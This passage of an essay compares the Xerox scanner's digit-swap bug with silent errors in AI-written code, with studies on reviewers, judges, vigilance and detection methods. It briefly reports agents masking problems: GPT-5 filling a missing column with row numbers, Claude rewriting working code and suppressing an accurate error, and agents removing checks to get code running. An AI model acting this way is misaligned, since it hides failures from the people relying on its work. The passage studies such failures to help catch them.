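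A reader can easily approve the incorrect line, since `highs[-3:]` is the normal way to get the last three items of a list in Python. The line would be correct if the trading software added the current bar to the list only after running the program. To find the fault, the reader has to know when the software adds that bar, which the line does not show. But anyone who looked at the number of trades would notice that the program never made one.

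The other fault is harder to notice from the results because the program keeps trading. Suppose the trader wants a stop-loss 2% below the price at which the program bought. The program buys at 100, so the stop should stay at 98. The faulty program instead resets the stop at the end of each bar to 2% below the latest close. The table shows a price that falls by 1 per bar.

| Bar after buying | Close | Correct stop during the bar | Faulty stop during the bar |
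|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| 2 | 98 | 98.00 (sells) | 97.02 |
| 3 | 97 | | 96.04 |
| 4 | 96 | | 95.06 |
| 5 | 95 | | 94.08 |

The correct program sells at 98 and loses 2%. The faulty program's stop moves down with the price and stays below it. If the price kept falling by 1 per bar, the faulty program would not sell until the price reached 49, because only then would a fall of 1 equal 2% of the previous close, 50.

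The only difference may be that one line has `close * 0.98` instead of `entry_price * 0.98`. The faulty version resembles a trailing stop, a common rule that raises the stop as the price rises but never lowers it. A simple test might also miss the fault. If the price drops from 100 to 97 in the first bar, both programs sell because their stops are still the same. The test has to include a slow fall to expose the difference.

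### A judge that reads the code

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer would detect such faults, using the judge from another trading benchmark, QuantCode-Bench. The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a fixed prompt. It reads the trader's instruction and the finished code and decides whether they match, without running the code.

The judge accepted all 363 programs that it judged, including all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures and 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's. Its approval was therefore no evidence that a program was right. The share of silent failures among Opus 5.5's programs was 27.5% both before the judge read them and among those it approved.

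When the researchers paired an instruction with a program written for a different task, using a different type of signal, the judge rejected the program in all seven cases. With so few cases, a judge that caught only two-thirds of such mismatches would still have a more than 5% chance of rejecting all seven. But the judge evidently could recognise the wrong strategy, while missing faults in how a program carried out the right one.

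*MintEval* tests only one prompt and one model, which is much older than Opus 5.5. That is too little evidence to extend this conclusion, as the paper does, to any evaluation whose final step is to read code instead of running it against a reference. A reviewer could find both faults by reading alone if it worked through a few prices, as in the examples above.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code with planted faults and found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a loop that ended at the wrong point and a mistake in the leap-year rule. Detection was much less consistent for faults that required knowledge of a particular field. When four models from three families each reviewed five such functions five times, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. In all five reviews of a rate-interpolation function in an earlier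 round, the AI reviewer missed that the function used the wrong method, raised an unrelated point about sorting, and declared the function correct.

Each experiment used only five functions, so those percentages are weak evidence about AI review in general. But they are consistent with the trading results, because anyone who knows the calendar can spot a mistake in a leap-year rule, while the right interpolation method depends on what the user wanted.

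A model judging code may also be biased towards code that another model wrote. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models tended to overrate the correctness of AI-written code and underrate that of human-written code. The most common reason they wrongly accepted a function, in 37% of cases, was that they missed incorrect behaviour. Some of the functions didn't check for empty values, although the description explicitly required it.

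Making the judge stricter can cause more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often. A team would then have more to investigate, and might start to ignore the alarms.

### Long watches and rare faults

Human readers have different weaknesses. Psychologists have studied one of them, declining vigilance, since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, notes that this happened despite extensive training and obvious motivation. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported laboratory experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in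 the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

Mackworth also tested some remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Training has also worked in at least one experiment, contrary to Voss's claim that nobody has found any that undoes the decline. The National Academies chapter describes how people practised a task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, and then performed it steadily. Such training is unlikely to help code reviewers, though, because judging unfamiliar code can hardly become automatic.

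Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity (the ability to tell a real signal from a false one) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a signal). Observers will miss more signals if they become less sensitive, but also if their sensitivity is unchanged and they become more reluctant to report. Some of the experiments in the review found a loss of sensitivity, while others found only a stricter criterion. People may also stop looking at the screen for a while, which can resemble a mixture of the two.

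A stricter criterion can be quite reasonable when faults are rare. Suppose that something about a program looks odd to a reviewer in 60% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones. If half of all programs are faulty, an odd-looking program has a 92% chance of being faulty:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92

If only one program in 100 is faulty, the same calculation gives about 11%. A reviewer who investigates will find nothing eight or nine times out of ten, and after enough false alarms will probably start to let such programs through.

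Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss rare targets far more often than common ones. Voss gives the miss rates as about 7% for common targets and 30% or more for rare ones. Experts also miss rare targets at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than they had during ordinary screening.

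*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has been hard to reduce and mentions evidence of it in airport security staff and drivers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

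If the effect carries over to code, reviewers will miss a larger share of faulty programs as models improve, but fewer may get through overall. At the miss rates above, a reviewer who sees 100 faulty programs in every 1,000 misses 7% of them and lets seven through, while one who sees ten misses 30% and lets three through. A rare fault that gets through may do more harm, however, because people who have seen hundreds of good programs will have less reason to doubt the next one.

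Reviewing code also differs from these tasks in ways that should help the reviewer. Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, but code stays on the screen and a programmer can run it. Experiments with programmers are therefore better evidence of how many faults they miss.

### How often programmers notice the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them but contained a planted fault in the other two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

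They corrected 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

The easiest task was to add up a customer's charges, with separate rules for approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a customer is charged 50 and then refunded 50, the total should be 0, but the faulty program returns 50. A participant who tested only an approved charge and a cancelled one would have seen the right answer and missed the error.

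Most participants did check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more faults in other ways. Attempts failed most often at an early stage, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for. In five attempts, the wrong result was on the screen, but the participant did not realise what it meant.

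Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the fault and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier programs had done. They checked about as often as before but found the fault more often when they did. The feedback effect that Mackworth found could explain this, but so could practice. Seeing a test fail may also have briefly made people more careful. They corrected 12 of 24 silent faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in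 between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

A third of the programs in this experiment had a silent fault, a much higher share than a programmer would expect from a good agent. If rare faults are harder to notice, people may catch fewer than 39% of them in ordinary work. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have got more attention, so people may catch more faults when the work matters to them.

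In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right, and asked them to decide whether the assertion was correct. The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. If they had guessed at random, they would have rejected equal shares of both, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they leaned towards acceptance.

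One function returned the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The incorrect assertion included a condition that seemed to remove repeats but did not, so it required [1, 1] and would have failed on the correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

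Missing a fault of this kind would not necessarily cause a silent error, because an assertion that rejects a right answer stops the program. The experiment is better evidence about how well people follow unfamiliar logic. Explanations in plain English did not help them. With incomplete explanations, programmers judged the assertions less accurately than with exact ones, and felt more confident than with no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions and explanations. Newer models might explain their code better, but a clearer explanation could also make a wrong assertion more convincing.

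The two experiments gave different results on whether experience helps. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers judged better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners corrected 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers corrected 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference in that experiment.

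Giving a human reviewer an AI-written review does not seem to solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, in which 917 students received AI-written code with deliberate bugs. But the software showed them which tests had failed, so the study measures how well they repaired a known fault, not whether they would have noticed it.

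### What people say about checking AI code

Surveys and interviews often ask programmers how much they trust AI-written code. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, the answers varied widely. These answers may help predict who will use the tools, but they do not measure how many faults programmers find, because a programmer can distrust a model and still miss its mistakes.

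People's accounts of how they review code can differ from what they do. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 software practitioners reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but some was labelled as AI-generated. Many participants said they had read the labelled parts more thoroughly. They did look at them for longer, by about 60% for one complex 25-line passage, but the jumps their eyes made across the code stayed the same length, whereas closer reading normally shortens them.

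Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code to make the task realistic, but they did not measure how many the participants found. The extra time might therefore have helped participants find more faults, even if they were not reading more closely. In field data, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been finding more faults, or may have needed longer to understand the code.

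## Where the copier comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares the Xerox scanner with the AI cases. An "original" here means a correct version that somebody could compare with the output.

| Case | Wrong output | Check it escaped | Check that exposed it | Original? | Does the error repeat? | Could one fix end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox scans | Digits replaced by other digits | Reading the scan | Other figures on the page, then the paper | Yes, while the paper exists | Identically on one model, differently on another | Yes, for new scans |
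| Documents edited by models | Altered or missing entries | None applied | Reversing the edit and comparing | Yes, the earlier version | Not measured | None known |
| Transcribed pages | Replaced words and names | Reading the transcript | The page image | Yes | Varies between models | None known, though training helps |
| Missing column | Row numbers in place of data | Running the code | Reading the repaired line | No | In all ten GPT-5 trials | Unknown |
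| Wrong patches | Repairs based on a misreading | The agent's decision to submit | The benchmark's tests | Only once developers have fixed the bug | Usually | None known |
| Insecure patches | Dangerous commands left in place | Functional tests | A security scan and manual review | No | Often, across agent frameworks | None known |
| Trading programs | Rules carried out wrongly | Running the code, and an AI reviewer | A reference program | Only in the study | Not measured | None known |

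In the code cases, a correct version existed only where researchers had written one or developers had already solved the problem.

### Counting the errors that get through

Writers who cite the scanner tend to conflate two claims. The first is that, of two equally wrong outputs, the one that looks right will usually do more harm. The second is that a tool that is rarely but convincingly wrong can do more harm than one that is often and obviously wrong. Someone choosing a tool needs to know whether the second claim is true, which depends on how often each tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

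undetected errors = outputs × error rate × share missed

Suppose a clumsy tool and a polished one each produce 1,000 outputs.

| | Clumsy tool | Polished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Errors caught | 196 (98%) | 12 (60%) |
| Undetected errors | 4 | 8 |

The polished tool makes a tenth as many errors but lets through twice as many. This happens because its errors are ten times rarer but people are 20 times as likely to miss one (40% against 2%). In general, if e is the error rate and m the share missed, the polished tool lets through more errors only when

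m(polished) / m(clumsy) > e(clumsy) / e(polished)

If people caught 80% of the polished tool's errors, both tools would leave four uncaught errors, and above 80% the polished tool would leave fewer. It would also leave fewer with 60% caught if its error rate fell below 1%. A tool that is wrong less than 0.4% of the time does better than the clumsy one even if nobody checks its output, so the warning stops applying at some level of accuracy.

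Counting errors also leaves out how much harm each one does. Let c be the harm from an error that somebody catches, mostly the time to find it and redo the work, and d the harm from one that gets through. The total is 196c + 4d for the clumsy tool and 12c + 8d for the polished tool, so the polished tool does less harm overall unless d is more than 46 times c. If catching and correcting an error takes ten minutes, the totals are equal when an undetected error does as much harm as losing nearly eight hours. A wrong date in a newsletter probably does less harm than that, and a wrong load on a building plan could do far more.

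The calculation treats all undetected errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which introduced DELEGATE-52, describes the errors it found as sparse but severe. A low error count is not very reassuring when the errors a tool does make are severe.

The share of errors missed depends on the check as much as on the tool, so a single figure for how often people miss AI errors is incomplete. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests that models wrote from the stated requirements caught all 41 bugs in a set of programs, while tests written more freely caught 20. Most of these bugs were missing rules about which inputs to accept, so the perfect score may not carry over to other faults. Model-written test suites did much worse in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026),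 detecting at most about 30% of the faults even with descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

### Whether people check less as tools improve

Axios suggests that if AI becomes accurate enough often enough, people might stop checking it altogether. In the formula, m would rise as e falls. Suppose the polished tool's error rate halves to 1%, and people respond by catching only 20% of its errors instead of 60%. Then 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 8 errors get through, the same number as before. But less checking can't offset every improvement. At an error rate of 0.5%, at most five errors can get through, even if people catch none.

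The best evidence on checking comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. From January 2024 to April 2026, the study tracked their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

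So people did check less, but apparently mainly because they had twice as much to check. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers who trusted AI code too much would presumably have commented less and approved it faster.

Less review did not lead to a visible rise in faults. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, while warning that such measures miss many defects. The formula shows why the warning matters. A team can only undo errors it has found, so these measures count

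outputs × error rate × (1 − share missed)

This figure stays low if the code is good, but also if people have stopped noticing that it is bad.

In public projects, people took part in reviewing 42% of the agent-written pull requests that had a review and 47% of the human-written ones, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). A much-quoted comparison shows a larger gap, with 8% for agent-written pull requests and 25% for human-written ones, because it excludes those reviewed by both people and AI. People did spend some of their effort differently on agents' work, where a quarter of their comments were commands to an agent.

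### What the scanner and the models have in common

The strongest similarity is that the output keeps its form while its meaning changes. A false 8 looks like a real one, just as a faulty trading rule reads like a sound one. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that errors of logic and meaning were among those that studies reported most often, while models learn syntax more easily. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that is better at form than at meaning, although human programmers also have tools that remove their syntax errors before anyone counts them.

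The comparison is weaker on trust. People trusted scanners because copying machines had always reproduced what was on the page. By Kriesel's account, even Xerox's own support staff either didn't believe him or were amazed. Language models have no such record, and most people who program with them have seen them fail. These programmers' trust must have another source, such as the polish of the output or a run of recent successes.

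However, people who know about the risk don't always check. Axios reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations. Its author almost certainly knew that a model's output can be made up.

Late discovery is the hardest part of the comparison to test, because the Xerox bug went unnoticed for eight years and coding agents have not been in wide use for that long. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked repairs to merged pull requests for 30 days and found that half of the repairs in that period came within the first week, for agents and people alike. A study that stops after a month cannot find an error that takes years to surface. The paper also cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced issues flagged by software that inspects code without running it were still in the latest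 version of the projects. Many such issues are harmless, so this is only weak evidence of long-lived errors.

### What running the code can catch

Unlike a scan, a program can be run, and its user can watch what it does. Programmers often complain that language models invent functions or whole software libraries. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these models, argues that this is the least harmful mistake a model can make, because the program stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. The programmer or a coding agent can then correct the mistake, whereas an invented fact in an essay has no such test.

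Willison's point supports the scanner comparison as much as it limits it. An invented function is like a blurred page, because the error is easy to notice, and Willison says the real risk is mistakes in code that still runs. He adds that model-written code usually looks excellent, with good names and convincing comments, which can lead a reader to skip the checks. Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, answers that this ranking is a reason to worry, because if the mistakes people complain about are the least dangerous, the others must be worse. The two disagree mostly about how reassuring the ranking is.

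Willison does overstate how quickly an invented function shows itself. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that uses it. Consider these lines from an imaginary booking program:

```
if month == 2 and day == 29:
    schedule = calendar.leap_schedule(year)
```

Python has a `calendar` module, but it contains no function called `leap_schedule`. The program will run without error until 29 February of a leap year, which might be almost four years after somebody installed it. A compiler for a stricter language, such as Rust, would reject the invented name before the program ran. Willison writes that when he has assumed a rarely used branch of a program worked, without trying it, he has nearly always come to regret it.

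How much it helps to run the code therefore depends on how much of it runs and what the programmer compares the result with. In the missing-column case, every line ran and the numbers were still wrong.

### Compilers, translations and the Vendetect patch

A scanner has one right output for each page, whereas a request for a program usually has many, and the person asking may not have decided between them. Trail of Bits gives the example of "add error handling", which could mean catching errors, validating the input, returning error codes or writing to a log.

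Its engineer was replying to people at a conference who expected developers would soon never need to look at code. These people compared language models to compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a processor. Programmers once worried about losing control to compilers too, and now hardly any of them read the instructions a compiler produces.

The reply is that programmers could stop checking a compiler's output because a compiler has to preserve the program's meaning. It can carry out an addition in different ways, but if it turns the addition into something else, everyone agrees that it has a bug. Language models don't have to meet this requirement. The engineer admits one gap in the compiler's guarantee. Code that handles secrets sometimes has to take the same time for every input, so that an attacker can't learn anything from the delay. Most languages give the programmer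 no way to specify this, so the compiler doesn't have to preserve it.

By this standard, a scanner belongs with compilers. It is always supposed to reproduce the page, so Kriesel could call a false 8 an error without asking what anyone had wanted. The engineer also emphasizes determinism, or giving the same output every time, but this matters less, since one of Kriesel's scanners made the same error every time.

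Even a request to translate code can be ambiguous. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate from C into Python a function that adds 1 to a whole number. All three produced the obvious translation without a warning that it changes the meaning. A whole number in C has a maximum, commonly 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define what happens if a program adds 1 to that maximum. Python returns 2,147,483,648.

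This example is weaker than the engineer suggests. The two functions give the same result for every number below the maximum, so the translation is right wherever the C function has a defined meaning. It would cause an error only if another part of the program relied on what a particular compiler did at the maximum. As the article says, no translator could know that from the function alone. A careful translator could still have mentioned the possibility.

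The Vendetect patch, which stopped a crash but left the output empty, is a better illustration. Vendetect looks for code that one project has copied from another. Claude blamed the crash on a function that called itself repeatedly, which in Python can exhaust the available memory if it goes on too long. Claude rewrote the function to use a loop and broke its logic. But the way the function's inputs were built meant it could never have called itself more than a few times. The real cause was a pair of files in the developer's project whose names differed only in a capital letter, which macOS normally treats as the same name. Vendetect had correctly reported the resulting error, but the long technical trace that followed made it look like a fault in Vendetect itself.

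Claude therefore changed working code to fix a nonexistent bug, and suppressed an accurate message. The function it changed did not contain the information that would have prevented this, just as a scan that wrongly shows an 8 does not contain the correct digit.

However, the existing unit tests, which check small parts of the program, exposed the error as soon as the engineer ran them. An agent that ran those tests before submitting its patch would have had the same warning. A new human colleague might also have suspected the complicated function, and Trail of Bits recommends treating a model's code like the work of a junior developer who has never seen the project before.

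### Repairing the tool and repairing its output

Compilers have bugs too. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) mentions that a testing program called CSmith found many in widely used C compilers, though none in the optimiser of CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness. Few people use compilers with such proofs. Eline argues that ordinary compilers are dependable because, when somebody reports a bug, the developers can find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test that would fail if the same fault came back. Nobody can do this with a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers that no one wrote individually.

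The Xerox scanner's wrong digits had a single source, shape matching, and they stopped when a patch removed it. A model's errors can come from many sources, including a missing fact, a misread bug report, an ambiguous request and a reward for passing weak tests. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* adds that models learn from public code that is itself full of bugs. Developers can still make a type of error less frequent by retraining, as Cursor did with broken tool calls, but retraining doesn't guarantee that the model will never make that error again.

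Xerox could repair its scanners but not the pages they had already scanned, whereas code written by a model can be corrected like any other software. Once somebody notices that a program leaves the first number out of an average, they can fix the line, add a test and rerun the program on the old data. This works as long as someone still knows what the program was meant to do and nobody has acted on the wrong results in the meantime.

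### Human programmers make silent errors too

People also write code that runs but does the wrong thing. Trail of Bits says that a model's error rate should ideally be lower than a person's and that models are "not even close", but it gives no figures. Several studies have since compared models with people, with mixed results.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) comes closest to comparing programmers and coding agents under equal conditions. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by applying 15 geometric conditions to radar readings. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was then tested on a million more. The 2026 study gave the same specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and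 programming language.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Most of the others failed in obvious ways, by producing no program or crashing. Twenty-seven of the 48 made no mistakes on the million inputs, whereas most of the human versions had failed at least once. The agents' versions averaged 387 failures per million, but one version, with 10,469, accounts for more than half of the total.

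Silent errors can easily get through decent testing. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.9996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92).

Many of the agents' versions also shared a mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but the faulty versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit were 6, a faulty program would wrongly find that the points didn't fit. Shared errors are not peculiar to models, since Knight and Leveson's programmers had also tended to fail on the same inputs, often because of geometry.

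The agents did at least as well as the people on this task. The task was unusually favourable to the agents because it had a detailed specification that has been public for decades, so some of the models may have seen solutions in training. The human programmers were students, and several of the agents' models are now out of date.

The evidence from ordinary projects is less favourable to agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a later change repaired a specific fault within 30 days in 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of such a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The agents dated from the first half of 2025 and may have had different tasks from their human colleagues. Like the reverts at He's company, the repairs count only errors that somebody found. The same agent opened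 about 70% of the pull requests that repaired an agent's work, so part of the gap could be because agents go back and fix their work more readily than people do.

Model-written code may differ from human code more in the kind of errors it contains than in their number. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions written by people and had older models rewrite each one from its description. The models' versions were about half as long. Automatic scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java, but fewer severe memory faults in their C. The scanners looked for suspicious patterns and did not test whether the functions worked. The models also saw only a description, while the human authors knew the whole project. Still, a reviewer who has learned to look for typical human mistakes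 might miss the ones models make.

A comparison by the AI evaluation group METR mostly shows how hard it is to find a fair human standard for AI-generated code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed patches without being told who or what had written them. They accepted 68% of the human patches and about half that share of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some rejections were for poor style, not errors. The AI systems had one attempt each, while the human patches had already been reviewed and merged, and METR says the conditions were not equal. The maintainers still rejected almost a third of the human patches, so a rejection is an unreliable sign that a patch is wrong.

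The reply that people make silent errors too is therefore correct, and for well-specified tasks a good agent may make fewer. But it concerns only the error rate, one of the three terms in the formula. If a company merges three times as many changes as before, and its agents' error rate and its reviewers' miss rate are the same as they were for human code, three times as many errors will get through, along with three times as much working code.

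## Ways to make silent errors visible

Nobody can find a silent error from the wrong output alone, so every method of exposing one adds information from somewhere else. This might be a digit calculated from the original number, a programmer's knowledge of what a file should contain, a known answer, a second program or a formal statement of the requirement. The added information has to be independent of the error, because a source with the same mistake will agree with the wrong output. (Xerox's removal of pattern matching worked differently, since it ended the digit swaps but did nothing to reveal the old ones.)

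### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit that an organisation calculates from the rest of a number and adds to the end. Retail barcodes use a simple rule. Multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3, add the results, and choose a last digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. For the account number 2641,

2×1 + 6×3 + 4×1 + 1×3 = 27

so the check digit is 3 and the full number is 26413. If a scanner turns the 6 into an 8, the sum becomes

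2×1 + 8×3 + 4×1 + 1×3 + 3 = 36

The sum is 36, which is not a multiple of ten, so anyone who repeats it will know that the number is wrong but not which digit changed. Soft pattern matching stores far more extra information, enough to restore the original character.

The barcode rule catches every change to a single digit, but several changes can cancel out. The number 66617 is valid, with a total of 40. If all three sixes become eights, the total is 50 and the number still passes. The rule would also have missed the errors on Kriesel's floor plan, even if the room areas had carried check digits. The scanner seems to have copied whole numbers from one box to another, so each copy would have included a valid check digit.

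A check digit takes little effort to add, but someone has to add it before the error occurs. If a scanner added one after misreading a 6, the check digit would match the wrong number. Prices, doses and room areas rarely have check digits.

### Programs that stop when data are missing

A programmer often knows something about the data that the program could check. If every order in a shop's records should have a price, these two lines of Python handle a missing one very differently:

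```
price = order.get('price', 0)   # a missing price becomes 0
price = order['price']          # a missing price stops the program
```

Suppose a program averages the prices of three orders, but only two have prices, 40 and 60. If the program counts the missing price as zero, it returns 33.33, which looks reasonable. If it instead stops and reports which order has no price, the error becomes visible. Programmers call this "failing fast".

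If a check stops the program at every error, one bad record among a million can halt an overnight job, and a program that controls a machine may not be able to stop safely. A common compromise is to set the bad records aside, carry on and report how many there were, which works if somebody reads the report. An agent told to get a program running may also remove the check, much as GPT-5 replaced Twiss's missing column with row numbers.

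Failing fast doesn't detect a value that is present but wrong. A limit on prices might reject 6,500 in place of 65, but it would accept 85.

### Tests that somebody has seen fail

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 or more and otherwise charges 5. An agent writes this:

```
def delivery(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The program wrongly adds a charge of 5 to an order of exactly 50. Someone who writes tests by reading the code might try 40 and 60, which both give the right answer. A model that writes tests from the code might even record 5 as the expected charge for an order of 50. Someone who starts from the shop's rule would probably test 50, because that number is in the rule, and would expect a charge of 0.

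Writing the test before the code also lets the programmer check the test. If a placeholder charges 5 for every order, a test for free delivery at 50 should fail. A test such as `assert delivery(50) == delivery(50)` passes even with the placeholder, because it doesn't check what the charge is.

A model that writes tests for its own finished code skips this step. One objection is that such tests can be an empty formality, because they all pass and nobody knows whether any of them could fail. Reading the tests closely would help, but people who have a model write them because they find testing tedious are unlikely to do that. They could instead break the code on purpose, confirm that a test fails, and then restore the code. Or a person could write the tests and have the model write the code.

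In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) asks for similar evidence from anyone who submits a change, even if an agent wrote it. He says they must see the code work correctly themselves, then supply an automated test that fails if someone reverts the change. He wants agents to follow both steps too. By "proven" he means demonstrated, since a few trials leave most inputs untested.

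These habits take time and require someone who knows what the program is for. They also don't catch a misreading of the requirement, such as the one behind Claude's Astropy patch, if the test and the code are both based on it.

### Rules that hold for every input

Programmers can test a program without knowing the correct output for each input by checking that its results follow a rule. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* describes rules that relate several runs of a program, while other rules apply to each run separately. *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of the second kind, in which Hypothesis, a Python testing library, feeds random lists to a sorting function and checks that no item in the result is larger than the next one. Programmers call this property-based testing.

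That rule sounds like a definition of sorting, but this program satisfies it:

```
def my_sort(items):
    return []
```

A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that the output must be in order, because an empty list has no items out of order. It fails a second rule, that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Only the correct answer satisfies both rules.

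Few tasks have such a neat pair of rules, and finding good ones is the main difficulty. The rule that order should not affect an average exposed the program that skipped the first number. The same rule would miss a program that divides by one more than the count of numbers, because that program returns 5.25 for 4, 8 and 9 in any order.

Language models can suggest rules. Anthropic built an agent that infers rules a piece of code should follow and tests them on many inputs. It found bugs that years of ordinary testing had evidently missed in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most heavily used Python packages. But people had to validate the findings extensively before reporting them. A model that infers its rules from faulty code may also mistake the fault for the intended behaviour.

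Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

### Old and new versions side by side

When new code should behave like old code, the old version's outputs can serve as the expected answers. Suppose an agent tidies up a rounding function by replacing `int(x + 0.5)` with Python's built-in `round(x)`.

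| Input | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

Python's `round` function rounds a number exactly halfway between two whole numbers to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2. A reviewer could easily approve a change that introduces it, since the new line is shorter and uses the standard tool. Running the old and new code on past invoices would reveal the difference if any amounts ended in .5. Random numbers with many decimal places almost never do, so real data are often better for this test.

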